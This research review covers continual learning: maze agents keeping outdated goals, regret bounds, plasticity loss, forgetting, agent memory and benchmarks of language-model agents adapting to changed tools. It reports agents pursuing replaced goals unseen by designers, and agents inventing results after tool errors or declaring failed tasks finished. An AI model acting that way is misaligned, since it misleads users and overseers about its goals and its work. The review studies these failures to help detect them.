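Suppose, for simplicity, that 1/τ is 2, all the numbers in w start at 0, and S has no effect, so an object's value is the sum of its two features. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross.

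| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

In this example, the agent ends up preferring its first goal to its second. With both objects in the maze, it would reach the red diamond first about 59% of the time and the red cross 36%. Its designers would see no sign of this during the second stage, because those mazes contain only the red cross.

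Brown and Young estimated S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in total, from the agents' choices. They used the same values for all 298 agents. The table shows how often their method correctly predicted the preferred object, excluding near-ties, compared with versions that ignore the order of training or everything before the last stage.

| Training history used | All outcomes | Leaving out episodes that reached neither object |
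|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| All stages, order ignored | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

Knowing about the first stage clearly improves predictions, but knowing the order adds little. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but fairly small effect, and that their method may not yet capture it fully. The figures in the table come from the same agents they used to estimate the 57 numbers, but the average prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on agents left out of the estimation. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. When they estimated the numbers only from agents with one stage of training, the error on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that used only the last stage.

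### Flexible means and an outdated end

These agents resemble the one at the fork that has a fixed goal and a current map. They could find their way through mazes they had never seen, but they were still partly drawn to a goal that training had since replaced. An agent that navigates flexibly can therefore still have an outdated target. Planning alone does not change this, because a network that plans internally, as the Sokoban agent did, could use its plans to reach an outdated target more efficiently.

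However, the experiment does not show that agents keep old goals despite evidence against them. In the two-stage training that Brown and Young analysed for persistence, the old goal never appeared during the second stage. The agents could not learn that it no longer earned reward, much as the caching agent at the fork cannot correct its value for a turn it never takes. The two-object tests also had no correct answer, so going to the old object was not strictly a mistake. A stronger test would put the old goal in the maze during the second stage, when reaching it would waste moves and earn no reward.

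The mazes were also small and simple, and Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two goals. They trained each agent only once, although the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but perhaps not more complicated goals. Longer training might weaken early preferences.

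Large language models go through many more stages, including training on text, on examples of good answers and on rewards. Researchers could test whether early goals persist in them too by training copies of a model to book travel, rewarding cheap journeys in the first stage and fast ones in the second. For half the copies, all the options in the second stage would cost the same, so those copies would learn nothing new about price. For the other half, the second stage would include cheap, slow journeys that earned no reward. All the copies would then take the same final test, a choice between cheap, slow journeys and expensive, fast ones.

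The researchers would need to compare these copies with others trained only on speed, and with others trained in the reverse order. They would also need to test which journeys the model chooses before the first stage, because a language model may already tend to choose cheap ones, whereas Brown and Young's networks started with random weights. In a separate test, they would instruct the model to choose the fastest journey. If it could do so but chose cheap journeys without the instruction, its failure would come from its goal rather than a lack of ability.

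If the preference for cheap journeys persisted only in copies that had received no evidence against it, better coverage in the second stage would be enough to remove it. If it also persisted in copies that had received such evidence, across several model sizes and lengths of training, the finding from the mazes would extend to large models in a more worrying form. The researchers should also predict each copy's choices from its training history before running the final test. If those predictions were accurate, developers could look for an outdated goal before deployment, even in situations their tests had not covered.

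## Can a network keep learning as fast as its world changes?

An agent that never stops learning can eventually correct an outdated value or drop an outdated goal. But it learns of a change through the rewards it gets, so it usually loses some reward before it adjusts, however good its algorithm. Neural networks have two further problems, loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting.

### The least any learner must lose

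*Dynamic regret* measures how much reward an agent loses by not keeping up with a changing environment. At each step, we take the average reward of the best action at that step and subtract the average reward of the action the agent chose. Dynamic regret is the sum of these differences over all T steps. At the fork, after room A's reward fell to 0, the caching agent gave up 30 units of reward before switching, so its dynamic regret after the fall was 30.

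We also need to measure how much the world changes. The *variation budget*, B, limits the total change in average rewards. In the simplest version, we find the largest change in any action's average reward between each step and the next, then add up these changes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fall in one action's average reward from 1 to 0 uses 1 unit of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year.

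Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, prove that for any learning algorithm, some pattern of change within the budget makes its dynamic regret at least of order B^(1/3) T^(2/3). They assume that rewards are noisy and that the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. The proof constructs a difficult world, which in a simplified form with two actions looks like this:

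1. Divide the T steps into blocks of H steps. Nothing changes within a block.
2. In each block, make one action better than the other by about 1/√H, choosing afresh which one it is.
3. An average of H noisy rewards has an error of about 1/√H. The agent therefore can't reliably tell which action is better before the block ends, and it loses about H × 1/√H = √H per block.
4. There are T/H blocks, so the total loss is about T/√H. Shorter blocks cost the agent more.
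5. Shorter blocks also use more of the budget. Each switch uses about 1/√H, so all the switches together use about T/H^(3/2). Setting this equal to B gives H = (T/B)^(2/3), and a total loss of about B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Dividing by T gives an average loss per step of about (B/T)^(1/3). If T is a million and we ignore constant factors, B = 1,000 gives blocks of 100 steps and a loss of about 0.1 per step, while B = 1 gives blocks of 10,000 steps and a loss of about 0.01. Change that is a thousand times slower therefore cuts the loss only tenfold. If change continues at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to T and the average loss does not approach zero. Under the big world hypothesis, an agent should never stop learning, but even such an agent may keep incurring loss as its environment changes.

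Better planning or more computing power would not remove this loss, because the agent lacks information. Even knowing when each block began would not help. But this is a worst case, and real changes often follow a pattern. An agent that has learned the pattern, perhaps from broad training, may predict the next change and lose less.

When choosing between a few actions, an agent can come close to the limit by averaging each action's rewards over only the last w steps. A long window includes outdated rewards, which adds about wB to total regret, while a short one leaves more noise, which adds about T/√w. The best window is again about (T/B)^(2/3) steps. This is the same trade-off as choosing the learning rate at the fork, and the right setting depends on B, which the agent rarely knows. Cheung and colleagues therefore use a second learning algorithm to try different windows and favour those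 that yield more reward. The regret of this method is of order B^(1/4) T^(3/4), or about 32,000 instead of 10,000 in the example with B = 1.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, removed most of this penalty. Their method, MASTER, runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for different lengths of time and always follows the copy with the shortest scheduled run. The short runs detect large changes and the long runs detect small ones. Without knowing how much the world will change, MASTER achieves regret of the order of whichever is smaller,

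√(LT) or B^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T

where L is the number of periods within which nothing changes. Suppose that a million steps contain four sudden changes of size 1, so that L is 5 and B is 4. The first expression gives about 2,200. If the same total change arrives as a steady drift, the second applies and gives about 17,000. For an ideal learner, a few large changes can be much cheaper than many small ones.

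Much of this carries over to reinforcement learning. The lower bound still applies because a repeated choice with no lasting consequences is a special case of reinforcement learning. For tasks divided into episodes, Wei and Luo treat each whole policy as one action and each episode as one step, so their result covers changes in both rewards and transitions. Tasks that never restart are harder because MASTER must be given either the amount the world changes or the longest it could take to get from one state to another. Otherwise, its regret bound has an extra T^(3/4) term. For tasks with many steps, these guarantees cover agents that use tables or linear models, and deep networks can do far worse.

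### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The best-known demonstration is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to create a long sequence of tasks. In each task, they trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score from task to task meant the network was learning less well.

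Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers to learn useful features. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

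In a second experiment, the network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. It did better at first than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but fell behind after 40 kinds and finished 5% lower. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, since the network kept training on the old images.

The third experiment used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with PPO. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got steadily worse. Even when the friction never changed, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. An agent's own learning changes what it does and therefore what it sees, so its training data can shift even in a stable world.

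Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks. Many units became dormant, meaning they rarely responded to any input. A common type of unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and if this happens for every example, training no longer adjusts it. The remaining units became more alike, which left fewer distinct features to build on. The weights also grew, and methods that kept them small often preserved plasticity.

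Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training. The algorithm scores each unit by

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's current output and the w's are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.2 has a current contribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit has random incoming weights, which can provide a new feature, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it does not disturb the network. It is also safe from replacement for a set number of updates. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, a layer of 512 units replaced about one unit every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity. Together with a penalty on large weights, it also kept the walking robot learning through repeated changes in friction.

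The changes inside these networks are warning signs, but they do not fully determine whether a network can learn a new task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves this with artificial examples. In one, a network has nearly as many independent features as inputs, which is healthy by common measures. But it responds identically to the two inputs it must distinguish for the new task, and training makes no progress. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the strength and reliability of the training signal on the new task instead. In two standard tests, this predicted more accurately which saved copies of a network would learn well. But it requires examples of the new task, so it cannot show in advance whether a network will be able to learn after a change nobody has foreseen.

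### How new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. On task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 10, so training moves the weights to (5, 5). On task B, the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 0. Only w₁ affects this prediction, so training lowers w₁ from 5 to 0 and leaves w₂ at 5. The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 10 to 5, although the correct answer is still 10.

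The model can solve both tasks with weights of (0, 10). Training on B alone doesn't find these weights because its gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) contains no information about A. Alternating between the tasks would find them. In a large network, many skills share the same weights, so training on a new task can interfere with skills that seem unrelated to it. A table with a separate entry for each task would avoid this interference, but learning one task would not help with another.

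Continuing to train on old examples helps, unless the examples are out of date, as they were in DreamerV2's replay buffer. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, a penalty as strong as the pull of the new task would leave w₁ at 2.5, so both answers would be wrong by 2.5. Protecting old skills can therefore make new ones harder to learn, which researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. It can also preserve answers that are no longer correct. If the correct answer to A had meanwhile dropped to 5, overwriting would have produced the right answer by luck.

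### Gradual and abrupt change

Most experiments on lost plasticity switch tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) tested whether the abruptness matters. In one experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and every new task gave the images new labels. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. Liu and Mou then moved from one set of labels to the next in steps. Accuracy still declined with two large steps per task, but stayed close to perfect with 50 small ones.

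A small language network that learned a series of ciphers showed a similar pattern. When the cipher changed abruptly, the network's score on new text fell to 20% after 50 tasks, but the score held up when the training data shifted gradually from examples of the old cipher to examples of the new one. In a third setting, which scrambled the pixels of images, even abrupt change lowered the score by only about 10 percentage points.

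Liu and Mou explain this with a theorem showing that ordinary training can follow a good solution as it moves, if each step changes the task only slightly. However, they assume that each new version of the task has an equally good solution close to the old one, which may not be true of real changes. The way they changed the digit labels may also have helped. Halfway between two tasks, the correct response to every image was to treat all ten labels as equally likely, so the network had to unlearn its old answers before it learned new ones. The cipher experiment has no such midpoint, so this unlearning is less likely to be the whole explanation.

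If plasticity survives gradual change, forgetting and instability may become the main problems. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) report evidence of this in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, published in May. They trained four simulated bodies to walk or run while the body's mass drifted, changing every ten episodes. They also tested agents in a slippery building where the chance of a failed action drifted. They compared methods that restore plasticity (continual backpropagation and resetting the network's last layer) with methods that protect earlier learning (elastic weight consolidation and synaptic consolidation).

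Synaptic consolidation keeps a chain of copies of the weights. Training changes the first copy directly. Each copy pulls its neighbours towards itself, and copies further down the chain change more slowly. The first copy can adapt to current conditions while the slower copies pull it back towards what has worked over a longer period.

The methods that protected earlier learning consistently did better than those that restored plasticity. Chua and colleagues varied the mass by 25%, 50% and 100% of the largest change the simulator could handle. Synaptic consolidation worked best on cached values when the drift was mild and on successor features when it was larger. Successor features are a version of the successor representation that predicts features of future states instead of the states themselves. Agents with six or nine copies learned better than those with three. The competing networks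 still did worse when they were made larger.

This is good evidence that stability mattered more in these tasks, but Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure plasticity directly. Each result averages only five runs. In their main experiments, the mass rose and fell in a noisy wave, so old conditions tended to return and remembering them was useful. Consolidating successor features kept its advantage under random drift and under a wave that did not repeat. The slippery building tests gradual change less clearly, because the rewards for the agent's two goals were also swapped abruptly.

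*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, June 2026) shows progress on the other problem. It defines plasticity as the share of removable error that a network eliminates with a fixed amount of training. If the network's error on a new task starts at 2.0, could fall to 0.5 at best, and falls to 0.8 after that training, its plasticity is 1.2/1.5 = 80%.

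Their method is designed to make the network learn equally fast in every direction. Training becomes unstable unless the learning rate is low enough for the direction that responds most strongly. Suppose one direction responds a hundred times more weakly than another. A rate that corrects the strong direction in one step takes about 69 steps to halve the error in the weak one. Rosseau and colleagues therefore keep each layer close to *dynamical isometry*, meaning that it passes on small changes in its input without stretching or shrinking them. They build this into a training method called AdamO, which can also revive dormant units. AdamO and their related methods matched or beat earlier ones on tests of continual learning, including reinforcement learning.

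They chose tests that cause plasticity loss, while Chua and colleagues chose worlds that drift, so both can be right about which remedy helps. Continual backpropagation likewise did well when friction changed abruptly and poorly when mass drifted. But the two experiments also used different learning algorithms, so the type of change may not be the only reason for the difference. Developers also can't assume that a slowly changing world is safe, because the ant-like robot lost the ability to walk even though its floor's friction never changed.

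The speed of change therefore has opposite effects on an ideal learner and an ordinary network. For the same total amount of change, the ideal learner can do better with a few sudden jumps, which are easier to detect. The network may do better with small steps because it can adjust its old solution instead of finding a new one.

### Agents that learn by writing to memory

Most agents built on language models keep their weights frozen and record what they learn in notes, stored conversations or reusable instructions, which they read before later tasks. Recording new lessons this way cannot damage the weights, but Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that the stability–plasticity dilemma returns in another form. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so old and new experiences compete for space.

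An instruction learned from one family of tasks can also harm performance on others. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports this effect in tests on repairing computer code. Over 27 randomly ordered sequences, an agent that retrieved instructions only for the current family scored 0.063 higher than one that used a single memory for everything, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with a single memory therefore scored slightly lower than the one that never updated its memory.

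To measure such learning, researchers have to separate it from what the model could already do. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. They calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has made 0.15 of a possible 0.60 improvement, a gain of 25%. The benchmark covers six areas, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and scores higher if it uses fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of the data changes format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

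The table shows the gain for three models. With full history, the agent keeps its whole conversation. The notepad is a set of notes that the model can edit. Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, while ACE maintains a playbook. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress long conversations.

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
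| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The results for the first two models support that conclusion for notepads, but Mem0 did as well as full history, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The sequences contained only tens of problems. Over months of work, the full history would no longer fit in the model's context, and the agent would need a way to choose what to keep.

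They also split each agent's gain into stability, its advantage on the first problem after the conditions change, and plasticity, its advantage after it gets feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable, while agents with full histories and Claude Code tended to be the most plastic. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

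Whether memory helps depends heavily on the tasks. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or methods, and compared them with ordinary sequences that did not guarantee such reuse. The controlled sequences showed clear differences between memory designs. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. By contrast, *SCLATE* (2026) reports that every memory system it tested beat having no memory, across ten models and 346 rounds of work. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

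The models in Continual Learning Bench date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested eleven models in 17 configurations in October, also identifies continual learning as a key challenge for current agents. All its models had frozen weights, so it doesn't show how well they would do if they kept training.

### A test at the scale of deployed models

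*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal deployed agent as one that learns from accumulated experience, keeps its earlier abilities and applies what it learns to future tasks. The detailed evidence on lost plasticity comes from networks much smaller than today's language models, and the memory benchmarks don't update the weights. A convincing test would have to track both plasticity and memory while updating a language model's weights. It would also have to run for far more than a few dozen updates, since Dohare's networks had clearly declined by their 2,000th task.

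Researchers could give four copies of a released language model the same computing budget and 2,000 batches of work from a changing software company. One copy would keep updating its weights, a second would use only written memory, and a third would do neither. The fourth would periodically retrain from the original weights on all the data that was still valid. The company would change abruptly in half the sequences of batches and gradually in the other half, but by the same total amount.

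At intervals, the researchers would give each copy an unfamiliar task and a fixed amount of practice, and do the same with a fresh copy of the original model. They would need to record scores at both the start and the end, since an experienced copy may finish ahead only because it started ahead, even though it now improves more slowly than the original. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) similarly measures how earlier work affects the starting point, exploration and final result of agents that carry out machine-learning research.

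They would also retest old tasks, scoring those whose answers were still correct separately from those whose answers had changed. A single average would not distinguish an agent that had forgotten something useful from one that had kept something outdated.

The case for continual training would be strong if, after 2,000 batches, the first copy still learned new tasks as fast as the original model, kept the old skills that were still useful, and earned more than the other three. If the copy with written memory did equally well, changing the weights would be unnecessary for this kind of work. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with change arriving eight times more slowly, which would halve the smallest possible average loss in the worst-case world behind the lower bound. If an agent's loss barely fell, the main obstacle would probably be the agent's learning rather than the speed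 of change.

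## Do language-model agents notice that a familiar strategy has stopped working?

An agent built on a language model can change its strategy in the middle of a task, even with frozen weights, because it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. If its usual method stops working, it has to notice the problem, work out what has changed, and find another way to reach the same goal. Several experiments from 2026 measure how often agents manage this, and some show which step fails.

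### Breaking one assumption behind a working solution

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type commands in a computer's terminal. In one example of a transition change, an agent's usual solution saves a file in a folder called /workspace, but it stops working when the folder is made read-only. The instructions and the test of success stay the same, and the agent can still succeed by restoring its permission to write to the folder.

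A program based on the language model GPT-5.5 produced such changes in four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. The program drops any task it never solves.
2. The program examines these attempts, lists what the solutions take for granted, and proposes changes that would break one of those assumptions.
3. It builds the altered environment and writes a new solution. It keeps the altered task only if the new solution works and the original reference solution fails.
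4. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and no attempt may cheat.

This gave 345 pairs of ordinary and altered tasks from three collections. Seven models attempted each task five times, without being told about the change. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on each kind of task.

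| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
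| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, and a model's score on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how much worse it would do. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary version of Endless Terminals but 12 points lower on the altered version.

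More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest. But Kimi 2.6 did best at its medium setting, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash adapted well with reasoning switched off.

These figures do not measure how often agents will fail when ordinary software changes. The program discarded changes that left the original reference solution working, as many real updates do, which makes the drop larger. It also discarded changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which makes the drop smaller. The researchers then chose the final pairs to cover a range of difficulty, so the mix of easy and hard changes reflects their design rather than how common each kind is in practice. A language model rated 72% of the changes as recognisable real-world events or better, but that rating does not measure how often they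 occur.

GPT-5.5 built the tasks and judged how the agents behaved, and it was also one of the models tested. The changes did affect the other models, since 91% to 99% of their attempts used the part of the environment that had changed, and few succeeded by avoiding it.

### What agents do when a method fails

In one altered task, an agent had to count the lines containing certain words in a set of log files. The altered files stored the same text in an encoding that put a zero byte between letters, so the usual search found nothing and gave no error message. On one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the result, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and counted correctly. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also found the zero counts suspicious on one of its attempts, but it repeated similar searches and then reported that the words were absent.

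A clear error message did not guarantee a better response. In another task, the agent had to start a server, but the altered environment blocked nohup, the command agents normally used. On one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. On another, it saw the same error but kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

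Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. An agent counted as *recognising* a change if it treated the effects as unexpected, *diagnosing* it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revising* its method if a new approach got past the obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% and revised its method in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

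The models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat failed methods. Grok-4.20 retried a failed method, or a trivial variation of it, in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 often stopped too early, declaring the task finished immediately after a failed or partial step in 31% of attempts. The three models that adapted best took between 1.4 and 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on ordinary ones. The three that adapted worst took less than one extra turn on average, even though they had more left to fix.

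Agents that revise their method seem to do better when they have first diagnosed why the old one failed. Grok-4.20 completed the task in 64% of attempts where it revised its method after a diagnosis, but in only 20% of those where it revised without one. The same pattern held for every model. Diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, since agents may diagnose easier problems more often.

### One small model, trained in two ways

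The terminal study compared finished models from different companies, so it cannot show how training produced their behaviour. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions, and the other by reinforcement, with most of its reward coming from correct final answers. Both used 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as how far apart two places are or what an adult ticket costs. The researchers replaced all names and phone numbers with random ones so the model could not answer from memory.

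The researchers then changed what the tools did. In the first change in the table below, the tool for adult ticket prices kept its name, but its new description limited it to service fees, and a tool with a new name calculated ticket prices. In the second, the price tool's description gave a different discount. In the third, the tools ran in the opposite order. For example, a search that used to take a phone number and return a name now took a name and returned a phone number. The agent could read the new descriptions in every case. The table shows the percentage of the 880 test questions answered correctly.

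| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A familiar name with a different job | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| A different discount | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Tools in the opposite order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The model trained by imitation tended to follow the old names and rules. Calls to the old price tool rose from 1.6% before training to 37.9% after 200 steps of imitation, and were still at 23.4% after 800. One of the model's wrong answers mentioned a new rule but still reflected the old one. The tool returned a discounted price of 18.8, which the new description said was 0.1 times the original. The model wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94. The correct answer is 188, and 94 is the result of dividing by 0.2, the factor for child tickets during training.

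The agent trained by reinforcement was more flexible. It followed the new discount without loss and sent only 4.8% of its calls to the old price tool, though that rate had risen from 1.0% early in training. More training therefore made both agents more likely to call the tool with the familiar name, but the effect was much larger under imitation.

Both models did poorly when the order of the tools was reversed, often acting as if the old order still applied. The reinforced model lost more than half its accuracy. After 400 steps of imitation, the model answered 80.8% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 13.4% of the reversed ones, fewer than before training. This resembles the swapped corridors at the fork, except that here the agent had an accurate description of the new order.

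The two models also failed differently when a necessary tool broke and nothing could replace it. The right response was to explain that the question could not be answered, which the imitation-trained model did in only 0.2% of cases. On one question it received an error message instead of a distance and reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres, as if the tool had worked. The reinforced model acknowledged the same error and sometimes declined to answer. At other times it made up a number, once writing "let's assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters". Lv and colleagues suggest that it made up numbers because every question in training had an answer, so it never earned reward by declining.

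The experiment tested one small model from 2024 in a simple, artificial setting. The researchers repeated part of it with a live service for driving distances and found the same general pattern. The result does not show that reinforcement always produces more adaptable agents, because the imitation-trained model's demonstrations were all flawless and none showed an agent recovering after a tool failed.

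### Rules that change without warning

In those experiments, the agent could learn of a change from an error message or a new description. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less help and tested newer models. In each of 256 scenarios, the agent sees a series of cases and chooses one of four actions, ordered from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines which action earns the highest reward. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see the reward for every action.

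Suppose an agent supervises a factory where high vibration and high temperature both call for stronger action. Partway through the task, the rule changes. Pressure might now matter instead of vibration, and high temperature might call for weaker action. No one tells the agent about the change, but it can see that its choices are producing worse results.

The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and GPT-6 Luna 35.1. Two of the eight models were so close to random that their scores had little room to fall. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches they had regained some of those points, but each was still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below its earlier level.

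Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the episodes that qualified for this comparison, and in 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one had reversed. They identified the new factor but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the new factor in 4.1%. A reversal may be harder to notice because the agent must discard something it had learned correctly.

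Agents that retested their old cases after the change were more likely to identify what had changed. But forcing agents to run tests before every batch raised the average number of different tests from 33.9 to 53.8 and lowered the average score by 2 points. Letting them keep the results of past batches in view instead raised the score by 9.4 points, and removing the change altogether raised it by 6.2. Much of the difficulty was therefore in choosing informative tests, which would have been a problem even under a fixed rule.

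### Shuffled tools

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, gave 28 computer tools meaningless names such as fn_efc8, so that agents had to find out what each did by trying it. An episode had five tasks, with up to 100 actions for each. In one version, seven of the names swapped tools between one task and the next. Fifteen models completed an average of 93% of episodes with ordinary names and 32% with meaningless ones. When the names also moved, completion fell further, to 23%. Most of the loss therefore came from removing familiar names. (A harder version, which also had random failures and time limits, brought the average down to 3%.)

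Some agents kept using a familiar strategy after it stopped working. Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, had learned which tool name searched for files. After that name moved to a different tool, calling it returned empty results. The agent treated the empty results as a sign that it was looking for the wrong file, and kept calling the same name with different search terms.

Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes even when the names moved, but it needed an average of 193.6 actions per episode, compared with 115.8 when the meaningless names stayed put and 25.6 with ordinary names.

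The agent could have recovered with fewer calls. Suppose the tools named 1, 2 and 3 used to read, search and list files, in that order, and the agent now needs to read a file. It calls 1, which now searches. The search tool used to be named 2, so the agent tries 2 next and finds that it lists. The list tool used to be named 3, so the agent tries 3, which reads. With two extra calls, the agent has found the read tool and learned what all three names now do.

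This takes six extra calls when seven names move in a single loop. Each task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is 0.708, so the average is 0.708 × 6 = 4.25 extra calls per task. In practice, moving the names added about 19 actions to each later task for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for Claude Sonnet 5. After discovering that a name had moved, Gemini tried the next name in the chain about as often as it would have by chance (11.0% against 10.8%), and Claude slightly more often (14.1% against 10.6%).

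Toh and colleagues treat this as a failure to reason from information the agent already has. That is fair, but the test is somewhat harsh. The agents had successfully tried only about three-quarters of the tools before the first shuffle, so they could not always follow the chain, and real updates rarely rearrange names in a loop. Claude's recovery every time, though inefficient, is probably a better guide to practical work than its failure to find the shortcut. Keeping written notes raised completion when names moved by an average of 14 points across the four models that used them.

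### Failing to notice, or failing to revise

One explanation for these failures is that agents do not detect the change. Another is that they detect it but keep to their old strategy anyway. The best evidence for the first comes from telling them. Singh and colleagues added a statement of the exact change to the instructions, without any advice on how to deal with it. To measure the benefit, they calculated

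recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on the ordinary task − success when not told)

If an agent succeeded on 80% of ordinary tasks and 50% of altered ones, and telling it about the change raised the second figure to 71%, it would have recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points it lost, or 70%. Across the seven models, recovery on Endless Terminals averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%.

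The statement told agents that the folder was read-only, which gave them the diagnosis as well as a warning, so this result may not show that detection is the main problem. Grok-4.20 already recognised that something was wrong in 80% of attempts, so a warning alone might have helped it little.

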